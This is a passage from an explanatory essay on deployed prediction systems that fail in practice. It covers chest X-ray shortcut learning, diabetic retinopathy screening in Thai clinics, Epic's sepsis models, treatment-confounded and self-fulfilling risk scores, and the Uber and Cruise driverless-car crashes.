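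Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that could keep passing tests at other hospitals indefinitely. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the positive images in the NIH data show the tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax, and it could still score well elsewhere because other hospitals use tubes too. But it might miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis.

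### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Distribution shift can also cause trouble when a model has not learned a shortcut. Google developed a model that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients, and nurses who sent photographs to a specialist could wait up to ten weeks for an answer.

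*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on observing and interviewing nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a model to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The model's designers had trained it on high-quality scans and made it reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

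At first, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. The model ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections delayed screening, and one nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral would take time and money, although the tool was meant to get more people screened.

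The model remained accurate in Thailand. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease. Screening led to referrals for 31.5% of all patients, whether for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

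The case meets the three conditions in a mild form. The model did well by its own measure, but Google's researchers regarded the unnecessary journeys and delays as a problem. These were caused by lighting, internet connections and distance, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. However, these studies do not show that anyone lost their sight as a result, and the alternative was a wait of up to ten weeks. Rejecting a blurred photograph was also sensible, since a guess could have given a false all-clear, and the problem was the journeys and delays that followed for the patient.

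The researchers could fix part of that without changing the model. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, they changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed a referral. Clinics could do the same with many systems that decline to answer, if someone is available to review the cases.

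### Shortcuts in newer models

Since Zech's and DeGrave's studies, developers have moved towards *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. *RoentMod* (2025), an image generator that modifies chest X-rays, offers the most careful recent test of whether these models still use shortcuts. Researchers can use it to add signs of one disease and see whether a model's score for another changes. For example, if adding fluid around the lungs raises the score for a lung tumour, the model is using the fluid as evidence of a tumour. Like DeGrave's marker swaps, this directly tests whether a change in the image causes a change in the score.

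Many publicly available models, including foundation models, used signs of one disease as evidence for another. This can be reasonable, because diseases often occur together and a radiologist who sees one may look harder for the other. It becomes a mistake when a model reports the second disease without any direct sign of it, or when the two occur together less often at a new hospital. In the RoentMod study, adding edited images to a model's training removed this shortcut and could improve the model. The method works only if someone suspects a particular shortcut and can produce realistic images without it.

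These results apply to models built for chest X-rays and do not show whether general-purpose chatbots that accept medical images have the same weakness. A chatbot's much broader training might make it less dependent on one hospital's habits, but it could also pick up accidental patterns from more sources.

### Would more data or local retraining solve the problem?

Zech's results partly support the view that the training data were too small or too narrow. In Indiana, the network trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the one trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai data. The intervals around these scores overlap, but pooling the data may well have helped. The pooled network was probably better than the others, but its test result at home was more misleading because it had the largest gap between its home and outside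 scores.

Whether an image's source is related to the diagnosis seems to matter more than the number of images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, while less biased and more accurately labelled data can. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest using only a suspected shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network does better than guessing, the shortcut is present in the dataset. They found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

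Even a clean dataset can create a shortcut when someone combines it with another. BIMCV, from Valencia, was one of the three clean datasets, but DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positive images from a BIMCV collection and their negative ones from elsewhere, and their networks learned shortcuts. Developers can avoid this by collecting positive and negative cases in the same places, or by matching the rate of disease across sources, as in Zech's balanced set. They may have to accept a lower test score.

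Developers cannot always correct for a bad dataset. One popular method, *unsupervised domain adaptation*, trains a model not to use features that reveal which source an image came from. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any feature that separates positive from negative patients also reveals the source, so the model cannot use it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore rule the method out for datasets like their first one.

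The other common proposal is for each hospital to retrain the model on its own patients. This removes the shift between hospitals and is probably worth doing where there are enough cases, but many hospitals will not have enough. The Indiana data contained 39 images with pneumonia, very few for training a network with millions of adjustable values.

A shortcut that keeps working can still add little to what a doctor already knows. It could be argued that such a shortcut does no harm, since a model that takes it into account will be more accurate if patients who need a portable X-ray really are more likely to have pneumonia. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows that the patient was too ill to leave the ward, so a model that mostly repeats this gives the doctor little information about the patient's lungs.

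A pattern can also stop holding at the hospital where the model was trained. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even a model trained only at Mount Sinai could have used the department as a shortcut. The two departments had bought portable machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. If the emergency department had later bought the same machines as the wards, a model that relied on the difference could have become less accurate without anyone changing the software.

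## Accurate predictions that do not help patients

A model can be accurate without being useful to the patient if it mostly flags what the doctor already suspects. To help, a risk score has to rank patients who will fall ill above those who will not. Its alarms also have to give staff new information while there is still time to act, and the staff's response has to leave the patient better off. Developers usually report only how well the score ranks patients, because they can calculate that from old records.

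Sepsis alerts are a good test of whether predictions help patients, because hundreds of hospitals use them and early treatment matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing, according to Karandeep Singh, a researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

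### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals and released its first sepsis model in 2018. Version 1 calculates each patient's score as a weighted sum and updates it every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709).

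By these figures, 843 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis, about 12%. Staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, even if they checked each patient only once. For most of those 843, the check would have added little, because doctors gave them timely antibiotics anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, one in every 38 flagged patients.

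Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with too low a threshold and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula (MedCity News, 2021). It pointed to a preprint from University of Colorado Health, where the model had been more accurate than the hospitals' existing early warning score.

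The complaint about the threshold is weak, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and the choice of one cannot explain a score of 0.63. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The point about tuning is stronger, since a model adjusted to Michigan's patients might have ranked them more accurately. The Colorado result is compatible with Michigan's, because a model that performs poorly can still outperform a worse one.

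Sepsis was also hard to predict at Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

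### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began. According to Singh, Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments. It had also timed the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore recorded what the health system did, as medical costs did in the software that used them to measure need. A model trained on that label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and training does not reward it for finding cases they miss.

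The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not mistaken and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues measured how much a model's score can depend on the definition used. They ran version 2 of Epic's model silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system, then scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three established definitions.

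| Definition and usual purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in each row, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC came only from the definition of sepsis. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs results that use the same definition. Alarms were most precise under Sepsis-3, even though another definition gave a higher AUROC. More than twice as many patients met the Sepsis-3 definition as met the SEP-1 definition.

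### Alarms that repeat the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and the orders go into the patient's record. If the model uses those entries as inputs, its score rises when the doctor already suspects sepsis. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that, in a later Michigan study, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before the first blood culture order. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concludes that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients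 before treatment.

As with the chest tubes in the pneumothorax X-rays, testing the model at a second hospital might not expose this, because doctors there order much the same tests. The researchers exposed it by checking when the model had enough data to raise an alarm.

Version 1 fails the first of the three conditions. It did well on Epic's own measure, which was what hospitals had to go on, but that measure gave credit for spotting sepsis after a doctor had already spotted it. That is not a sound test of an early warning, so version 1 is better described as performing poorly. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it.

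### Version 2 and the arithmetic of rare conditions

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

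| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Evaluations per case within four hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.26 | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 43 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are true. Michigan's low value follows from the rate of sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity. Of every 1,000 encounters, 41 involve sepsis. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is 0.60, so it catches about 25 and misses 16. Its specificity, the share of encounters without sepsis in which it correctly raises no alarm, is 0.83, so it raises false alarms in 17% of the other 959, or about 163. About 25 of the 188 encounters with alarms, or 13%,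 therefore involve sepsis.

In general, if p is the proportion of patients with the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

When p is small, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms because it applies to a very large group. To catch 60% of cases at Michigan and have half its alarms be true, the model would need a specificity of about 0.974. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but its alarms were more often true in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

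Version 2 is an improvement on version 1. In the 2021 study, version 1 caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for about 17% of Michigan patients without sepsis. Version 2 caught 60% at the same false alarm rate. The share of alarms that were true only rose from 12% to 13%, because sepsis made up a smaller share of encounters in the later study. Had sepsis been as common as in the earlier study, at 6.6% of encounters, about 20% of version 2's alarms would have been true. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But version 2 also performed better than version 1 at all four health systems when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients.

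The new model also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, its median warning time before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop when they excluded scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, while excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference.

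Some patients got no usable warning. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases began under those conditions. Wong and colleagues excluded these cases. If we count them as misses, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases in advance.

### How many alarms is too many?

A positive predictive value of 13% may be tolerable. If each of the 188 flagged patients needed one ten-minute check, staff would spend about 31 hours finding 25 cases, or 75 minutes per case. About 7% of the Michigan patients with sepsis died of it before leaving hospital, so a hospital might well consider that time worthwhile.

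The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the 13% figure counts an alarm as true if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs to know about the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues judged each high score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, staff needed 24 to 69 evaluations per case of sepsis. At ten minutes each, the 69 evaluations at Michigan would take eleven and a half hours. Staff who get that many false alarms may also start to ignore the true ones.

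Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that a model can look much more accurate when evaluated per patient than per prediction. They ran version 2 of the sepsis model silently during 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Evaluated once per patient, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When each prediction was evaluated over the following eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

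Part of the difference comes from how the per-patient method picks scores. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score from the whole stay. But those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

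Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting them for several hours after one goes off. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour mute cut the average AUROC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, useful one. Their preprint probably understates how well the best available version performs, because the hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. Dutta and colleagues found that, after local training, the model had an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours.

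Version 2 comes closer than version 1 to meeting the first of the three conditions because it ranks patients well on a reasonable definition of sepsis. Whether it meets the second is unknown. These studies show a heavy burden of alarms, but they do not show that it harmed patients.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

A model can also rank patients correctly and still give dangerous advice if its accuracy depends on the treatment they have been receiving. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

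One of the models learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. The model's data recorded the asthma and the survival, but its prediction did not account for the intensive care.

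Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 patients with asthma die despite intensive care, compared with 11 of 100 patients without asthma on an ordinary ward. A model that predicts a lower risk for the asthma patients is correct. If the hospital therefore sends those 100 patients home and 20 die, using the prediction has caused 15 more deaths, because the lower risk depended on intensive care.

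The researchers found the rule because that model consisted of rules people could read. The most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided against using it on patients because it could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Caruana and colleagues propose models whose separate terms doctors can inspect and correct. Such inspection helps when a doctor recognises a pattern as absurd, but it offers less protection against a treatment effect that looks medically plausible.

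### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the asthma example, a hospital that kept checking the model would eventually see that it was ranking patients badly, because the supposedly safe group would start dying more often than the other. In other cases, the harm makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it was helping.

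In an invented example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. If all are treated, 40 of the first group and 80 of the second survive for six months. Without treatment, only 10 of the first group survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 10 |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 | 80 |
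| Total survivors | 120 | 90 |
| AUROC for predicting survival | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Under the new policy, 30 more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises. For a model that only sorts patients into two groups, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as proved in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who come from the group with the better outlook, and specificity is the share of deaths that come from the other group. Before the change, these are 80/120 and 60/80, which average 0.71. Afterwards they are 80/90 and 90/110, which average 0.85. The AUROC rises because the policy widens the gap in survival between the two groups.

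A model can also help patients and appear less accurate as a result. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A hospital uses a model to identify the high-risk group and gives them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might stop using it.

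Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain poor results such as those from Michigan in 2021, but it is unlikely to explain much of them. In the 2026 study, version 1 ran in the background without triggering alerts, so nobody was acting on its scores, and its AUROC was still as low as 0.65 at one health system.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match observed rates, so 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, using it has not changed outcomes. Among patients given the same prediction, the survival rate must equal that prediction at both times, so it cannot have changed. Either their treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect.

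In the tumour example, checking calibration would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 10% now survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. If the hospital retrained it on the new data, the model would learn to predict 10%. Its predictions would then be well calibrated as well as better at ranking, but the patients would still go without a treatment that helps them.

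The proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The study used no patient data, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. The result is most relevant where doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid treating people they do not expect to benefit.

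Sepsis alerts are less likely to cause this kind of harm because they direct extra care towards high-risk patients, but they can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's results. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the model's introduction, and silent tests, in which no doctor saw the scores, gave similar per-patient AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who would benefit most from an early warning.

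### Trials that measured what happened to patients

Since accuracy can rise while patients do worse, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend *cluster randomised trials*, which give the model to some randomly chosen groups of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Comparing patients' outcomes at a hospital before and after it installs a model is weaker evidence, because other things change in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

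The largest recent trial of sepsis alerts tested a much simpler tool than Epic's. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The wards switched it on at different, randomly chosen times. After adjustment, patients on wards with the alert were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 23%).

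According to Wong and colleagues, version 2 predicts sepsis better than this three-sign score, but there is not yet better evidence that it saves lives. It may well save more, depending on whether staff respond to its alarms. The Saudi wards may also have had more to gain from any alert than a hospital that already uses one. The trial's result also relies on the researchers' adjustment for changes over time, because more wards had the alert as the trial went on.

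An earlier and smaller trial suggests that even version 1 could help in the right setting. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth to usual care with or without a sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the flag group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The trial took place at a single hospital and cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of involving a pharmacist. A mediocre score with a pharmacist ready to act on it may help patients more than a better score that nobody is free to act on.

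## Driving systems facing situations their designers did not include

A driving system acts on its own predictions many times a second, often with nobody able to check them, so its designers have to work out in advance the situations it will face on the road. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert, by contrast, can look at the patient before acting.

Designers of a driving system begin by choosing its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to work. For example, the test cars Uber ran in Arizona in early 2018 drove themselves only on routes the company had already mapped in detail. They could drive at up to 45 mph on ordinary roads, but not on highways or in snow or heavy rain. Uber allowed testing at night. The software would not switch on away from a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge whether the weather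 was suitable.

A domain of this kind defines where and when a car may drive, but not what will happen there. A car can fail inside its domain because its sensors miss something, such as a child standing behind a parked van, or because its software misclassifies something they detect. Better sensors might help with the first problem but may do nothing about the second. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the sensors detected the victim in good time.

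### Tempe: a pedestrian whom the software never labelled as one

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, the car was travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

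The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Hard braking could have stopped the car in about two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
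| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the lane beside the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown where she was heading. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new record of positions, the software gave her the usual goal for an object of that type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that meant travelling along the lane, but she was walking across the lanes. Judging by the width of the road, she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, an ordinary walking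 pace.

These rules were useful in ordinary traffic. The assumption about lanes is right for nearly every car and cyclist, and it lets the software predict their movement after one or two observations. Treating unknown objects as stationary presumably keeps a car from reacting to every bin and cardboard box near the road. The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber's software discarded the positions when the label changed, but a plausible reason is that a new label may mean the sensors have picked up a second object close to the first. Combining the positions of two objects would give a path that neither of them took. The rule works badly when the label keeps changing for a single object, as it did here.

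The goals the software could assign to a pedestrian also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Uber had reason to expect people to cross this way. Its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block, and its training course had them practise for it with motorised dummies.

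### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around an object it treated as stationary. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a more sudden change in braking than a set limit allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not warn her that the delay had begun.

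Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is dangerous because a driver behind may not stop in time. Uber's self-driving cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say whether false alarms caused any of those collisions.

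Once that second had passed, the car would use its hardest permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, so it never braked that hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The four seconds in which the software kept discarding the pedestrian's positions probably mattered more than the lost second. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if the car had begun braking within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would still have reached the same spot at about 35 mph, because the limits allowed the brakes to come on only gradually. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have arrived at about 23 mph and slightly later, which might have given her time to get clear.

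Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had arranged for Volvo's system to turn off whenever its own was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

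### The operator and the company

Uber's design relied on an attentive person behind the wheel. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

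The NTSB also found that Uber had made this failure more likely. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

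The car in Tempe needed correcting because of how Uber had designed it. The operator's inattention could be called negligence, but it only explains why nobody corrected the car.

The Tempe crash meets the second of the three conditions, since Uber plainly regarded the death as a bad outcome, but the first is doubtful. The car reported no faults and followed Uber's braking rules, but its task included telling pedestrians from vehicles, and it failed at that for more than five seconds. Uber also did not treat the system as a finished product that had passed its tests, which is why it employed operators.

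Whether the third condition is met depends on which omission we consider. Adding a rule that pedestrians sometimes cross away from crosswalks would not have been enough, because the software would not have applied it to something it had labelled a bicycle. Keeping the woman's earlier positions would probably have helped more. Uber later simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. But the new version also labelled her correctly, so we can't tell from the simulation which change prevented the collision. Tempe fits the pattern only in part, because the prediction and braking rules match it but the labelling was just poor performance.

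### Cruise: a routine manoeuvre with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She suffered severe injuries.

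Cruise (2024) released the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the crash, with parts blacked out, in a filing to a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the analysis's timelines with those in a law firm's report on Cruise's response. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show the company in the best possible light, because Cruise paid for them while it was trying to regain the public's trust.

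| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; the car is doing about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
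| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car begins to pull over |
| +5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop the car |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The Cruise software correctly labelled and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Nearly two seconds before they collided, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it used those predictions only to check whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. This simplification is reasonable most of the time, because what two other road users do to each other rarely affects a third. It also saves a lot of calculation, since a car tracking 30 objects has 30 paths to compare with its own but 435 pairs of objects that might collide with each other. However, it left out the possibility that a collision in the next lane could throw someone into the Cruise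 car's lane.

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, which seems right. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the car did. At night, people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and the car would then have needed more than a second to stop. Exponent also suggested that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is harder to accept. By Exponent's own figures, a command to brake 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. Software that treated a collision in the next lane as an emergency would have had 2.1 seconds to give that command, which should have been more than it needed.

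Koopman argues that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The software would have had to react instantly, because she landed at the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. A slightly later response might still have reduced her injuries, but the car sped up a little before it braked. Koopman also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had slowed down, it would have been further back and moving more slowly when she fell.

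### Why the car pulled over

The dragging is a clearer example of a rule failing outside the situations it was written for. The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it determined from the object's tracked position just before the impact. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

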